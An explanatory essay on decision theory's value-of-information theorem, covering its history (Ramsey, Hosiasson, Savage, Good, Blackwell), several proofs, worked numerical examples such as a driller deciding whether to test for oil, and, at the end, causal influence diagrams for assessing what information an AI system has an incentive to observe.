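# The value of information theorem and what it implies about information-seeking agents

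## How the choice to look before deciding is modelled

The value of information theorem is a result in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. It says that an agent (any person, firm or machine that makes choices) that maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by taking free information before it decides, and often expects to gain. Many writers call it Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, whose 1967 note is the version philosophers of science discuss most. The theorem does not depend on what the agent wants, so if its assumptions hold widely, agents with very different aims share a reason to seek information.

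### The driller's decision

A driller owns the rights to a plot of land that may have oil under it. She can choose between two acts, drilling and not drilling. A state is a way the world might be that affects how well an act turns out, and the two states here are oil and no oil. The utility of an outcome is a number representing how much she values it. Drilling has a utility of +70 if there is oil and −30 if there is none, and not drilling has a utility of 0 either way.

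She does not know the state, but she has a credence in each, that is, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Her credence in oil is 0.4, so her credence in no oil is 0.6. The expected utility of an act is its average utility over the states, each weighted by its probability:

EU(act) = Σ P(state) × U(act, state)

The expected value of drilling is (0.4 × 70) + (0.6 × −30) = 10, and the expected value of not drilling is 0, so she drills if she has to decide at once.

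Now suppose a geologist offers her a free test that comes out positive on 80% of plots with oil and negative on 80% of plots without. The test is a signal, an observation with several possible results whose probabilities may depend on the state. Its two results form a partition, a set of propositions exactly one of which is true, even though the test is fallible. A positive result doesn't settle whether there is oil, but she can be certain that the result was positive.

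Two states and two test results make four possible cases. The driller's credence in "oil and a positive test" is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Her credence in "no oil and a positive test" is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so her credence in a positive test is 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.44.

What should she believe once she sees the result? The standard Bayesian answer is conditionalization: on learning E, she adopts as her new credences her old credences conditional on E, where

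P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

After a positive test, her credence in oil rises from 0.40 to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73. After a negative test, which has a probability of 0.56, it falls to 0.08 / 0.56, or about 0.14. At 0.73 the expected utility of drilling is about 43, so she drills. At 0.14 it is about −16, so she leaves the land alone.

With this she can compare testing first with drilling now, case by case.

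| Case | Probability | Utility if she drills now | Utility if she tests first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, positive test | 0.32 | +70 | +70 |
| Oil, negative test | 0.08 | +70 | 0 |
| No oil, positive test | 0.12 | −30 | −30 |
| No oil, negative test | 0.48 | −30 | 0 |
| Expected utility | | 10 | 18.8 |

The difference, 8.8, is the value of information: the expected utility of deciding after the signal minus that of deciding now, before subtracting any cost. In general form it is

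Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) − maxₐ EU(a)

where e runs over the possible results, a runs over the acts, and EU(a | e) is the expected utility of a computed with the credences the agent has after learning e.

In the second row of the table, the test does harm. The oil is there, but the test misses it, and the driller forgoes the 70 units she would have had by drilling without the test. She is worse off even though what she learned, that the test came out negative, is true. The theorem concerns what she should expect before testing, and doesn't guarantee that she will be better off in every case. Before the test, the 48% chance of avoiding a dry well outweighs the 8% chance of losing a good one.

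The philosopher Richard Pettigrew makes the same point about true but misleading evidence. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (2024), he also argues that this tradition's real achievement is the scoring method used in the table, more than the theorem proved with it. An agent's credences are worth, in a given case, the utility in that case of the act they lead the agent to choose. Gathering evidence is worth, in each case, whatever the resulting credences are worth there. The agent then averages these values over the cases, weighting each case by its current credence in it.

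The statistician Leonard Savage (1972) modelled the same choice slightly differently in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. He starts from a "basic" decision problem and builds a "derived" one, in which the agent picks a plan that assigns an act to every possible result. The driller has four such plans. Always drilling has an expected utility of 10, never drilling has 0, drilling only on a positive result has 18.8, and drilling only on a negative result has −8.8. The best plan is the one she would follow anyway by conditionalizing and then choosing the best act, so the two models agree.

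### Why gather more evidence?

The theorem grew out of a puzzle about probability and evidence. In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated the requirement of total evidence, which says that a reasoner applying a probability should calculate it from all the relevant evidence available. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic inference and the concept of total evidence*, illustrates the requirement with a man named Jones, who is between fifty-five and sixty. An inference about whether Jones will live another fifteen years is illegitimate if it uses only part of what the reasoner knows about his age. Suppes adds that the requirement may be impossible to meet in practice, because if Jones is a personal acquaintance, nobody could write down everything they know about him.

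Carnap treated probability as a logical relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence, which made his requirement of total evidence hard to justify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he assigned the requirement to the methodology of induction, the rules for using inductive logic. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) recounts an example A. J. Ayer gave in 1957, a bet on a horse called Eclipse. Ayer imagined one probability that Eclipse will win given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given that fact and many more. On the logical view, both probabilities are correct relative to their own evidence. Ayer objected that this view does not explain why everyone would rather base a bet on the second.

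The driller is in the same position. The probability of oil is 0.4 given what she knows today, and about 0.73 given a positive test. Neither figure is a mistake, and a rule that she use all the evidence she has does not require her to ask the geologist for more.

Graves (1989) separates the question of whether to use the evidence one already holds from the question of whether to get more, and reads Good as mainly concerned with the first. Good himself saw that his proof applied most directly to making a new observation. To bring Carnap's requirement under it, he proposed treating existing evidence as a kind of record. Consulting the record is then an observation like any other, and an agent that maximizes expected utility has reason to consult it if doing so takes almost no effort. The argument works, though it seems a little strained for evidence one already has in mind, since there is no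 separate act of consulting to decide on.

### Who found the result

C. D. Broad and John Maynard Keynes noticed the puzzle before Ayer did. Broad discussed it for five pages in a 1914 book. In his *Treatise on Probability* of 1921, Keynes asked whether one should prefer to act on the probability that rests on more knowledge, and found the question "highly perplexing". He called the amount of evidence behind a probability its "weight". Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, used the same term in a two-page manuscript from the 1920s, in which he answered Keynes's question.

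Ramsey died in January 1930 without publishing the manuscript. Brian Skyrms found it among his papers in 1986, and it was published as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Nils-Eric Sahlin, who introduced it, also pointed to a non-Bayesian discussion by Charles Sanders Peirce from the 1870s. Ramsey considered an unknown proposition, such as that there is oil, and plotted the expected utility of the best available act against its probability. He proved that this curve always bends upwards, from which the value of evidence follows. As Skyrms observes in *The Value of Knowledge*, Ramsey could have stopped at the case where the agent learns whether the proposition is true. He also let the agent learn another proposition that only shifts the probability of the first, as the driller's test does. Ramsey found that the expected gain is positive unless the new proposition is irrelevant.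 That strong conclusion assumes that the agent can adjust its act by small degrees. The driller, who can only drill or not, might get relevant evidence that is too weak to change what she does.

The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published the first argument in *Why Do We Prefer Probabilities Relative to Many Data?* (*Mind*, 1931). She had spent the academic year 1929–30 in Cambridge, and she acknowledged a debt to Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability", then unpublished, which Richard Braithwaite had let her read. Her opening example is a playing card lying face down. The probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13 for someone who knows only that it came from a full pack, but 1/5 for someone who also sees a mark on its back and knows that a fifth of the marked cards are court cards.

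Hosiasson explained why the second figure is the better one to act on by comparing two long series of bets that differ only in how much the bettor knows about each event. Torsell illustrates this argument with a bag of coins in which red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue coins 30%. The bettor stakes one unit at even odds on heads or tails in each of a hundred flips, forty with red coins and sixty with blue. Someone who cannot see the colours gives heads a probability of 0.5 on every flip and expects to break even. Someone who can see them bets heads on red and tails on blue, and expects to gain 0.6 units on each red flip and 0.4 on each blue one, or 48 units in all.

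Hosiasson gave two versions of the argument. In the first, she assumed that the frequencies of events exactly match their probabilities, so the better-informed bettor ends up with at least as much as the less-informed one. She was dissatisfied with this assumption, so in the second version she compared only expected gains. She still made an assumption about how often each kind of case comes up, but Torsell thinks she did not need it.

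Her paper was then almost entirely overlooked. Torsell documents the neglect but does not settle on a cause. Several facts probably contributed. Hosiasson treated a special problem of repeated bets, two decades before there was a general theory of decision to fit it into. She published her more influential papers under her married name, Hosiasson-Lindenbaum, and the best known of them was on another subject, the confirmation of hypotheses. The Gestapo murdered her in Vilnius in 1942. Good credited later textbooks for parts of his argument, and the few writers who mentioned her paper afterwards did not discuss its connection with his.

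The result reappeared in two other fields in the early 1950s. "Comparison of Experiments" (1951), by the mathematician David Blackwell, became the standard reference in economics. Blackwell asked the broader question of when one experiment is at least as useful as another, whatever decision follows. Performing no experiment is the least informative case. Savage's 1954 book supplied the general theory that Hosiasson had lacked. In this theory, an agent whose preferences meet a few coherence conditions acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. Savage proved within it that if observing does not itself reduce the agent's utility, it cannot lower the value of a decision problem, since the agent can always ignore what it observes.

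Savage also worked through an example in which a shopper decides whether to buy none, one, two or three pounds of grapes of uncertain quality. Without further information, the best choice is one pound, with an expected utility of 1. Tasting a few grapes can give five possible impressions, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 plans for how much to buy after each impression. The best plan has an expected utility of about 1.26, so the taste is worth about 0.26 units of utility. Learning the quality for certain would raise the expected utility to 2.

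Good's 1967 note added little to the mathematics. It gave a very short proof for any finite number of acts, hypotheses and results, and it connected the theorem to Ayer's challenge. Good thought this connection was perhaps the note's main value, and remarked that "seventeen distinguished philosophers of science", Ayer and those who discussed his paper, had missed the link between total evidence and rational choice. One participant, the astronomer Ernst Öpik, may have come close. A footnote in the 1957 proceedings credits him with a formal argument that more information raises expected gain, but Torsell could find no published proof.

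### What the model assumes

Good's proof is so short that much of what it depends on is easy to overlook. Skyrms spelled out several of the assumptions, among them that the agent must know in advance how it will respond to what it learns. In full, the theorem as Savage and Good understood it requires the following:

- The information is free. It costs nothing to get or use, and gathering it changes neither the states, nor the acts available, nor the utility of their outcomes.
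- The agent chooses by expected utility in Savage's sense, so that its credence in a state does not depend on which act it is considering.
- The agent has a single, exact credence in each relevant proposition, and these credences obey the laws of probability.
- The possible results form a partition, and the agent becomes certain of the one that is true.
- The agent is sure beforehand that it will conditionalize on the result and then choose the act that is best by its new credences.

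## The theorem and three ways to prove it

Suppose that these assumptions hold, and let a* be the act the agent would choose if it had to choose now. (If several acts tie for best, a* is whichever one its way of breaking ties selects.) The theorem is the inequality

Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ EU(a)

The left side is the expected utility of looking first and then choosing, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. The two are equal if a* is still one of the best acts after every result to which the agent gives a positive probability. Otherwise, the left side is strictly greater.

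Pettigrew states this as two norms: an agent may always take free evidence, and she must take it when she thinks it might show a* to be worse than some other act. The requirement doesn't apply if the evidence could at most show another act to be equally good. For example, if a test could only raise the driller's credence in oil to 0.5 or lower it to exactly 0.3, where drilling and not drilling are equally good, she would lose nothing in expectation by drilling whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing to her.

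The geologist's 80% test does better than that. After a negative result, drilling is no longer the driller's best act, so the inequality is strict, with 18.8 on the left and 10 on the right. With a perfect test, she would drill only when there was oil, which is worth 0.4 × 70 = 28. Perfect information is therefore worth 18 units to her, compared with 8.8 for the 80% test, and no signal about the oil could be worth more than 18.

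### Good's proof

Good's method is to write the two sides of the inequality as sums of the same terms. The value of choosing now is

maxₐ Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s)

where s runs over the states. In any given state, the probabilities of the possible results add up to 1, so dividing each state's term among the results leaves the total unchanged:

maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ P(s) × P(e | s) × U(a, s)

The value of looking first is

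Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) × U(a, s)

By Bayes' theorem, P(s | e) is equal to P(s) × P(e | s) / P(e). The P(e) in the denominator is the same for every act, so it can come outside the maximum, where it cancels the P(e) already there. That leaves

Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ P(s) × P(e | s) × U(a, s)

Both expressions now contain the same inner sum over states, which we can call g(e, a). It is the part of act a's expected utility that comes from cases in which the result is e. Choosing now is worth maxₐ Σₑ g(e, a), and looking first is worth Σₑ maxₐ g(e, a). As Skyrms points out, the two formulas differ only in the order of their first two operations.

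The last step is short. For each result e, the largest value of g(e, a) is at least g(e, a*), because a* is one of the acts over which the maximum runs. Adding these inequalities over all the results gives

Σₑ maxₐ g(e, a) ≥ Σₑ g(e, a*)

and the right side is the value of choosing now. For the driller, the values of g are as follows.

| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | 18.8 | −8.8 | 10 |
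| Do not drill | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger entry in each column | 18.8 | 0 | 18.8 |

If she chooses now, she has to take one of the first two rows as a whole. If she tests first, she can take the larger entry in each column.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. In their example, the US government wants to maximize its citizens' total net income, and can either impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each State whichever regime raises that State's income most. The second scheme does at least as well as any national regime in every State. Since everyone lives in exactly one State, it also does at least as well in total. The States stand for the possible results of looking, and everyone living in exactly one State corresponds to the assumption that the results form a partition.

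The proof doesn't require the evidence to be reliable. In Ahmed and Salow's example, a bettor can stake $1 at even odds on a horse called Red Rum, and can listen to a tipster for free first. She needs some opinion about how often the tipster is right, but it can be unfavourable. Suppose she thinks the tipster is equally likely to predict a win or a loss, and gives Red Rum a 20% chance of winning if the tipster predicts a win and an 80% chance if he predicts a loss. Without the tip, she expects to break even whether or not she bets. If she plans to listen and bet only when the tipster predicts a loss, she expects to make 30 cents before she hears the forecast.

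### Ramsey's curve

Ramsey's proof starts from his plot of the best act's expected utility against probability, or best-act curve for short. If the driller's credence in oil is p, drilling has an expected utility of 70p − 30(1 − p), or 100p − 30, and not drilling has an expected utility of 0. Her best-act curve is therefore

V(p) = max(0, 100p − 30)

The curve lies flat at 0 until p reaches 0.3, then climbs in a straight line to 70 at p = 1. It is convex, which means that a straight line joining any two points on it, called a chord, never passes below it. Convexity holds for any decision, because the expected utility of a single act is a straight line in p, and the highest of several straight lines can only bend upward.

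The test will move her credence to either about 0.14 or about 0.73. The curve's height is 0 at the lower credence and about 42.7 at the higher one. The average of the two credences, weighted by their probabilities, is her present credence, since (0.44 × 0.73) + (0.56 × 0.14) is 0.4, allowing for rounding. The expected utility of testing is the average of the two heights with the same weights, so it equals the height of the chord at 0.4, which is 18.8. The curve's height there is 10, and the difference of 8.8 is the value of the test.

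Perfect information would move her credence to 0 or 1. At a credence of 0.4, the chord joining those two points of the curve has a height of 28, which is 18 above the curve. Ramsey's own diagram shows this gap as a vertical line segment, PQ, and in his note the length of PQ is the gain from the new knowledge.

The proof requires only that the curve is convex and that the possible later credences average out to the present one. With more than two results, Jensen's inequality replaces the chord: the average height of a convex curve at several points is never less than its height at the average of those points. With more than two states, the curve becomes a surface over the probability distributions on those states, and the same inequality applies.

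The derivation behind Ramsey's stronger result, for an agent that can adjust its act by small degrees, runs as follows. Let x be the quantity the agent controls, f₁(x) its utility if the unknown proposition is true, and f₂(x) its utility if the proposition is false. The agent chooses x to maximize p × f₁(x) + (1 − p) × f₂(x), and Ramsey calls the resulting maximum φ(p). At the maximum, the first derivative with respect to x is zero and the second derivative, D, is negative. Differentiating the first of these conditions with respect to p, and using the result to work out the second derivative of φ, gives

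φ″(p) = −D × (dx/dp)²

This is positive wherever a change in p changes the best x. The curve then has no straight stretches, so every chord lies strictly above the curve except at its endpoints.

A forecaster is in this position if he has to announce a number x between 0 and 1 as his forecast of oil, and loses (1 − x)² if there is oil and x² if there is none. His best forecast is his own credence p, and his best-act curve is −p(1 − p), which bends upwards everywhere. The 80% test raises his expected utility from −0.24 to about −0.16, and even a much weaker test would raise it a little.

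### The sure-thing principle

A third argument needs almost no calculation. Savage describes a businessman who is thinking of buying property and considers the next presidential election relevant to the purchase. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win. He concludes that he should buy, although he doesn't know who will win.

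Savage called the rule behind this reasoning the sure-thing principle. If an agent would not prefer act f to act g on learning that B is true, nor on learning that B is false, then it does not prefer f to g now. If it would also definitely prefer g on learning that B is true, and does not regard B as virtually impossible, then it definitely prefers g now.

Pettigrew applies the sure-thing principle to the choice between looking and not looking. Suppose the driller takes the test. If the result is positive, she drills, as she would have done without the test, and has no reason to regret testing. If the result is negative, she is glad she tested, because she would otherwise have drilled and now expects that drilling would lose her money. She will therefore think testing was at least as good as not testing after either result, and better after a negative one, so by the principle she should prefer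 testing before she knows the result. All of the test's value comes from the negative result, which has a probability of 0.56. Not drilling then saves her an expected 15.7 units, so the test is worth 0.56 × 15.7 ≈ 8.8 units.

An agent that maximizes expected utility always obeys the principle, because the expected utility of an act is an average of its conditional expected utilities:

EU(a) = P(B) × EU(a | B) + P(not B) × EU(a | not B)

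If g is at least as good as f in both terms, it is at least as good overall. The same holds for a partition with any finite number of members, and the proof of the theorem uses this general version when a test has more than two results.

Savage used the principle to motivate a postulate about acts alone. He did not adopt the principle as an axiom because it refers to what the agent knows and thinks possible, which his theory had not yet defined. Under this postulate, if two acts have the same consequences wherever B is false, the preference between them must not depend on what those shared consequences are. Savage thought hardly any other principle of decision was so readily accepted, though he admitted that his own first reaction to a set of gambles from the economist Maurice Allais had violated it. The third argument for the theorem does not apply to an agent that rejects the principle,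 and such an agent may have reason to refuse free information.

### True evidence that misleads

The theorem needs a proof because learning something true can lead an agent to make a worse choice. The driller's missed oil was one example, and Pettigrew gives another that involves no faulty test.

An agent knows that it is sunny, windy or rainy outside, and gives each a credence of 1/3. Staying indoors is worth 8 whatever the weather. Going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it is rainy, an average of 7, so the agent plans to stay in. The agent then learns that it is either sunny or windy. Going out is now worth an average of 10, so the agent goes out. It is in fact windy, so the agent gets 6. Without the information, it would have stayed in and got 8.

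To find out what the information was worth beforehand, suppose that its source was always going to report whether or not it was raining.

| | Sunny | Windy | Rainy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay indoors | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Go out | 14 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Learn whether it is raining, then choose | 14 | 6 | 8 | 9.33 |

The agent loses 2 units on a windy day and gains 6 on a sunny one. It considers the two equally likely, so it should want the report, even though it knows it has a one in three chance of being misled.

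Evidence like this misleads because it is incomplete. If the agent learned exactly what the weather was, it would choose the best act for that weather, so looking could not leave it worse off. With incomplete evidence, learning something true can leave it worse off in particular cases. The natural argument for the theorem, that more truth always helps, therefore fails, and the conclusion depends on the averaging in the proofs.

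The agent also calculates this average with its own credences, as Ahmed and Salow stress. If those credences are badly wrong, looking can leave the agent worse off on average. Suppose the driller is right that 40% of plots like hers have oil, but someone has wired the geologist's instrument backwards, so that it comes out positive on 20% of plots with oil and 80% of plots without. She still expects 18.8 units from testing first. Over many such plots, an owner who drilled only after a positive result would lose an average of 8.8 units a plot, while one who always drilled without testing would gain 10. The theorem allows this because it assumes only that her credences are coherent, not that they are accurate.

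### Comparing one signal with another

The theorem compares having some evidence with having none. It follows from a more general result about two sources of evidence, which Pettigrew credits to Hosiasson. From each source, the agent will learn which member of some partition is true. The first source is at least as informative as the second if, in every possible case, what the agent would learn from the first entails what it would learn from the second. Hosiasson's lemma is that the first source then has at least as high an expected value as the second. Its expected value is strictly higher if the agent gives positive credence to some case in which the act it would choose after learning from the second source is not among the best given what it would learn from the first.

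The proof applies the theorem repeatedly. Once the agent has the coarser result, the finer evidence is further free information, so the agent does not expect to lose by taking it before deciding. This is true after every possible coarser result, so it is also true on average. The original theorem is the case in which the agent learns nothing from the less informative source.

In the weather example, the agent's decision is worth 8 with no information, 9.33 if it learns whether it is raining, and 10 if it learns exactly what the weather is. For the driller, suppose a second geologist offers another free 80% test, and the two tests' errors are independent given the state of the plot. Her decision is worth 20.4 with both tests, compared with 18.8 with one. The extra 1.6 comes entirely from cases where the first test is negative and the second is positive. The two results cancel, her credence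 returns to 0.4, and she drills, which she would not have done after the first test alone.

The lemma ranks two sources only when the results of one subdivide the results of the other. It doesn't cover a choice between a test that is right 80% of the time and a different test that is right 90% of the time, because the driller couldn't work out the first test's result from the second's. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) covers such pairs because its criterion is only whether one experiment is at least as useful as the other for every decision.

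Checking this directly would mean going through every possible decision. Blackwell found an equivalent condition that doesn't involve decisions. According to QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, one signal is at least as informative as another exactly when adding random noise to the first can reproduce the second. For example, randomly reversing one in eight results of the 90% test produces an 80% test. An agent with the 90% test could always do this itself, so it can never be worse off than an agent with the 80% test. For the driller, deciding after the 90% test is worth 23.4. The converse is harder to prove. If adding noise to the first signal cannot reproduce the second, then the second is better for some decision.

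Ramsey's curve makes the condition easier to picture. A more informative signal spreads the agent's possible later credences further around its present one. The 90% test would move the driller's credence to about 0.07 or 0.86, and the 80% test would move it to about 0.14 or 0.73. Because the 80% test's credences lie between the 90% test's, the chord for the 90% test is at least as high at her present credence as the chord for the 80% test, for any convex curve.

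Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked in this way. Suppose a no-miss test is positive on every plot with oil, but also on half of the dry ones. A no-false-alarm test is never positive on a dry plot, but it misses half of the oil. Deciding after the no-miss test is worth 19 to the driller, and deciding after the no-false-alarm test is worth 14, so she should choose the no-miss test. Her neighbour has the same credences and the same 70 units to gain, but a dry well would cost him 100 units. He needs a credence in oil of about 0.59 before he will drill, and a positive result on the no-miss test would raise his only to 0.57. That test is therefore worth nothing to him, while the no-false-alarm test is worth 14. The no-miss test leads to a credence of 0 or 0.57 and the no-false-alarm test to 0.25 or 1, and neither range contains the other. One of these tests can be called more informative than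 the other only relative to a particular use.

Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that when there are only two states, tests can be compared by their errors of the first and second kinds, which here are drilling a dry plot and passing over a plot with oil. To rank above another test, a test must let an agent match any rate of dry wells that the other allows, without missing more oil. Blackwell also considered a weaker comparison that counts only decisions with a fixed number of acts, but with two states this makes no additional pairs of tests comparable.

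Another approach is to compare experiments only for certain kinds of decision. *Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2022) studies a class that includes monotone problems. In these, roughly, higher states call for higher acts, as when a firm chooses how much to produce without knowing demand. The paper gives a condition under which an experiment with two possible results is more informative than a given alternative for every agent with preferences in that class.

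## When free information is worth nothing and when it is worth something

A signal has positive value only if at least one of its possible results would change what the agent does. Suppose the geologist's free test is weaker than before, and comes out positive on 60% of plots with oil and negative on 60% of plots without. A positive result would raise the driller's credence in oil from 0.4 to 0.5, and a negative result would lower it to about 0.31. Drilling is her best act as long as her credence is above 0.3, so she will drill whatever the test shows.

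The test is therefore worth exactly 0. Drilling has an expected utility of 20 after a positive result and about 0.77 after a negative one, and their weighted average is 10, the same as the expected utility of drilling now. On Ramsey's plot, both of her possible later credences lie on the same straight stretch of the best-act curve, so there is no gap between the curve and the chord joining them. A negative result would stop her drilling only if this kind of test were right more than about 61% of the time.

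The test might still be worth something if she does not yet know what decision she will face. Suppose there is a 10% chance, independent of whether there is oil, that the cost of a dry well will rise from 30 units to 40 before she has to choose. At the higher cost she would need a credence of about 0.36 to drill, so a negative result would stop her, and the test would save her an expected 3.2 units. Since there is only a 10% chance of that cost, the test is now worth 0.32 units.

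Pettigrew shows that the theorem still holds when the agent is unsure which decision it will face, provided that it also updates on the decision it turns out to face. In his example, three states are equally likely, and a bet pays 3 units in the second state but loses 2 in the others. The agent can learn whether the third state holds. It may later be offered the bet, but only if the first state holds. If it learns that the third state doesn't hold and ignores what the offer reveals, it gives the first two states a credence of 1/2 each, accepts a bet it would have declined without the information, and loses 2 units.

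### Acts that already vary with the answer

Looking first lets an agent do different things in different states, so it may add nothing if the agent can already choose an act that does this. Suppose a contractor offers someone deciding whether to drill a contract under which he reads the result of the 80% test himself and drills only if it is positive, at no extra charge. Signing has the same expected utility for her as reading the result and then deciding, and it is still one of her best acts after either result. The value of looking therefore falls from 8.8 to 0, although the test is just as accurate.

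Pettigrew gives a general version with a coin that someone has tossed twice. The agent can learn how the first toss landed before choosing between two acts, whose utilities depend on both tosses. Suppose the menu also included two more acts. One matches the first act if the first toss was heads and the second act if it was tails, and the other does the reverse. Learning how the first toss landed would then be worth nothing to the agent, whatever its credences and the utilities of the acts, because the menu would already contain every combination that learning could have led it to.

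He reaches this observation through a case in which everything the agent might learn is false. Four states are equally likely, and a bet pays 1, 2, −1 and −1 in them. In the first state, the agent learns that it is in the second, and vice versa. The third and fourth states are swapped in the same way. An agent that believes what it learns will bet in the first two states and decline in the last two, which is the best choice in each state. Its expected utility is 0.75, compared with 0.25 if it bets without learning anything. The false evidence is worth having because it makes the agent's act vary with the state in the right way.

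Ahmed and Salow base their positive thesis in *Don't Look Now* on this kind of dependence. They defend Conditionality, the principle that a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can do so freely. They argue that looking before deciding is rational if and only if it is a way of doing this.

The proof is even shorter than Good's. An agent that makes its act depend on the answer to a question chooses from all the ways of assigning an act to each answer. Some of these assign the same act to every answer, so all the original options are still available, and adding options cannot make the best one worse. The argument assumes only that the agent's preferences put the acts in a consistent order, not that the agent maximizes expected utility. The agent also doesn't have to learn the answer. In one of Ahmed and Salow's examples, a bettor programs a computer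 to bet on heads or tails depending on what the coin is made of, which she may never learn. Conditionality implies that she should use the computer, while Good's theorem does not cover the case.

The answers to the question must form a partition, though for a different reason than in Good's proof, because overlapping conditions can lead to contradictory instructions. Someone who resolves to buy a car if it is Japanese, and not to buy it if it has four-wheel drive, cannot follow the plan when the car is a Japanese one with four-wheel drive, such as a Toyota Land Cruiser.

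Deriving Good's theorem from Conditionality takes two more assumptions. The first is that every observation completely answers some question the agent could have specified beforehand. Ahmed and Salow argue that this fails for inexact observations, such as a glance at a clock with no markings. The second is that choosing after learning the answer leads to the same outcome as choosing the best pattern in advance. This can fail for agents whose attitude to risk conflicts with expected utility theory. In either case, an agent could have reason to refuse to look at a test result but no reason to object to adding the contractor's offer to its menu.

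Conditionality is safer than Good's theorem because it is a weaker claim, and Ahmed and Salow call it a platitude. It is also less useful in practice, because contracts like the contractor's are rare and each one covers only the decision it was written for. If the driller reads the result herself, she can also use it when a neighbour offers to buy the plot.

### Agents for whom every relevant signal has value

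The 60% test is worthless to the driller because her best-act curve has straight stretches. If the curve is strictly convex, meaning it has no straight stretches, any signal that might change the agent's credence in the relevant state has positive value. For example, the 60% test would cut the expected loss from 0.24 to about 0.231 for the forecaster who loses the square of his error.

The philosopher Graham Oddie used a similar idea to explain why someone might run an experiment when nothing practical depends on it. In *Conditionalization, cogency, and cognitive value* (1997), he proposed that credences can have value as descriptions of the world, apart from any decision they guide. He showed that, under one constraint on how to measure this value, an experiment is worth performing if its result could change the agent's credences.

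Pettigrew states the result for measures of accuracy that are strictly proper. A measure is strictly proper if any agent with coherent credences expects those credences to score higher than any other particular set of credences would. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared distance between the agent's credences and the propositions' truth values, with true counted as 1 and false as 0. The accuracy version of the theorem is that, under the same assumptions about learning, an agent never expects looking to lower its accuracy. If it gives positive credence to a result that would change its credences, it expects its accuracy to rise.

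The proof is the same as Good's, except that the agent chooses among sets of credences instead of acts. After each result, the agent's new credences are the best choice when evaluated by those same credences. Strict propriety makes them the only best choice, so any change in the agent's credences also changes its choice.

Under strict propriety, the agent expects its present credences to be the most accurate, yet by the theorem it expects to do better by replacing them. Pettigrew's answer to this apparent contradiction is that strict propriety compares the agent's credences only with other fixed sets of credences. A plan to look and then update leads to different credences in different states, and the agent can consistently expect this plan to do better than any fixed set.

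As with practical decisions, the improvement in accuracy is only in expectation. In another of Pettigrew's examples, an agent has credences of 0.1 in sun, 0.4 in wind and 0.5 in rain, and it is in fact sunny. When the agent learns that it is either sunny or windy, its credences become 0.2 in sun and 0.8 in wind, and its Brier score for the three propositions (higher is more accurate) falls from 0.593 to 0.573. But if the agent was certain to learn whether it was raining, its expected score beforehand was about 0.95, compared with about 0.81 without the information.

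The Brier score can give some propositions more weight than others, so that accuracy about the fundamental nature of reality counts for more than accuracy about the number of blades of grass on a neighbour's lawn. Pettigrew also suggests setting an exchange rate between accuracy and ordinary utility. If the driller would give up 1 unit of utility to raise her Brier score for oil and no oil by 0.1, the 60% test is worth about 0.09 units to her. But expected utility theory does not require her to value accuracy, and if she cares only about the outcome of drilling, the test is still worth nothing.

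An agent with no interest in accuracy for its own sake can also have a strictly convex best-act curve. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Laboratories, described a gambler of this kind in 1956. The gambler's utility is the logarithm of his wealth, and he can stake any share of that wealth, at even odds, on either side of a fair coin. Without further information he stakes nothing. Now suppose he gets a tip that is right 80% of the time. If he stakes a share f on it, the expected change in the logarithm of his wealth is

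0.8 × log₂(1 + f) + 0.2 × log₂(1 − f)

The expected growth rate of his wealth is greatest when f is 0.6, at about 0.28 bits a round, where one bit is one doubling. Over many rounds, the tip lets his wealth grow by an average factor of about 1.21 a round. If the tip were right only 60% of the time, he would do best to stake 20% of his wealth, for a growth rate of about 0.03 bits a round.

The difference from the driller is clearest when the gambler already has a definite opinion. Suppose he gives heads a credence of 0.7, and a weak tip will move this to 0.65 or 0.75 with equal probability. He would stake 40% of his wealth on heads without the tip, and 30% or 50% with it. The tip is worth about 0.009 bits to him. A gambler whose utility is the amount of money he has would stake everything on heads in all three cases, so the tip would be worth nothing to him. The tip has value to Kelly's gambler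 despite his very large menu of stakes, because none of those stakes varies with the content of the tip.

### A test that needs only a diagram

So far, telling whether a signal has value has required knowing the agent's credences and utilities. Someone designing an AI system may know only which things influence which. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test that requires only that knowledge. The test uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows between points represent causal influences. One point stands for the agent's decision, one or more for its utility, and the rest for facts about the world. An arrow from a fact to the decision means that the agent observes the fact before it decides.

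In one of their examples, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The decision is the predicted grade, and the utility is the prediction's accuracy, so the predicted grade and the actual grade both have arrows to the utility. A chain of arrows runs from race to high school to quality of education to actual grade. The model observes each applicant's high school and gender, so both have arrows to the predicted grade. Gender has no other arrows.

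A fact that the decision does not influence can have positive value if an open path connects it to a utility that the decision can influence. Otherwise it is worth nothing, whatever the probabilities and utilities. The test uses the diagram with an arrow from the fact to the decision, added if there isn't one already. A path can follow arrows forwards or backwards, and it must stay open when the decision and all the agent's other observations are held fixed. Holding a point in the middle of a path fixed blocks the path, unless two arrows on the path meet head to head there. A head-to-head point blocks the path unless it, or something it influences, is held fixed.

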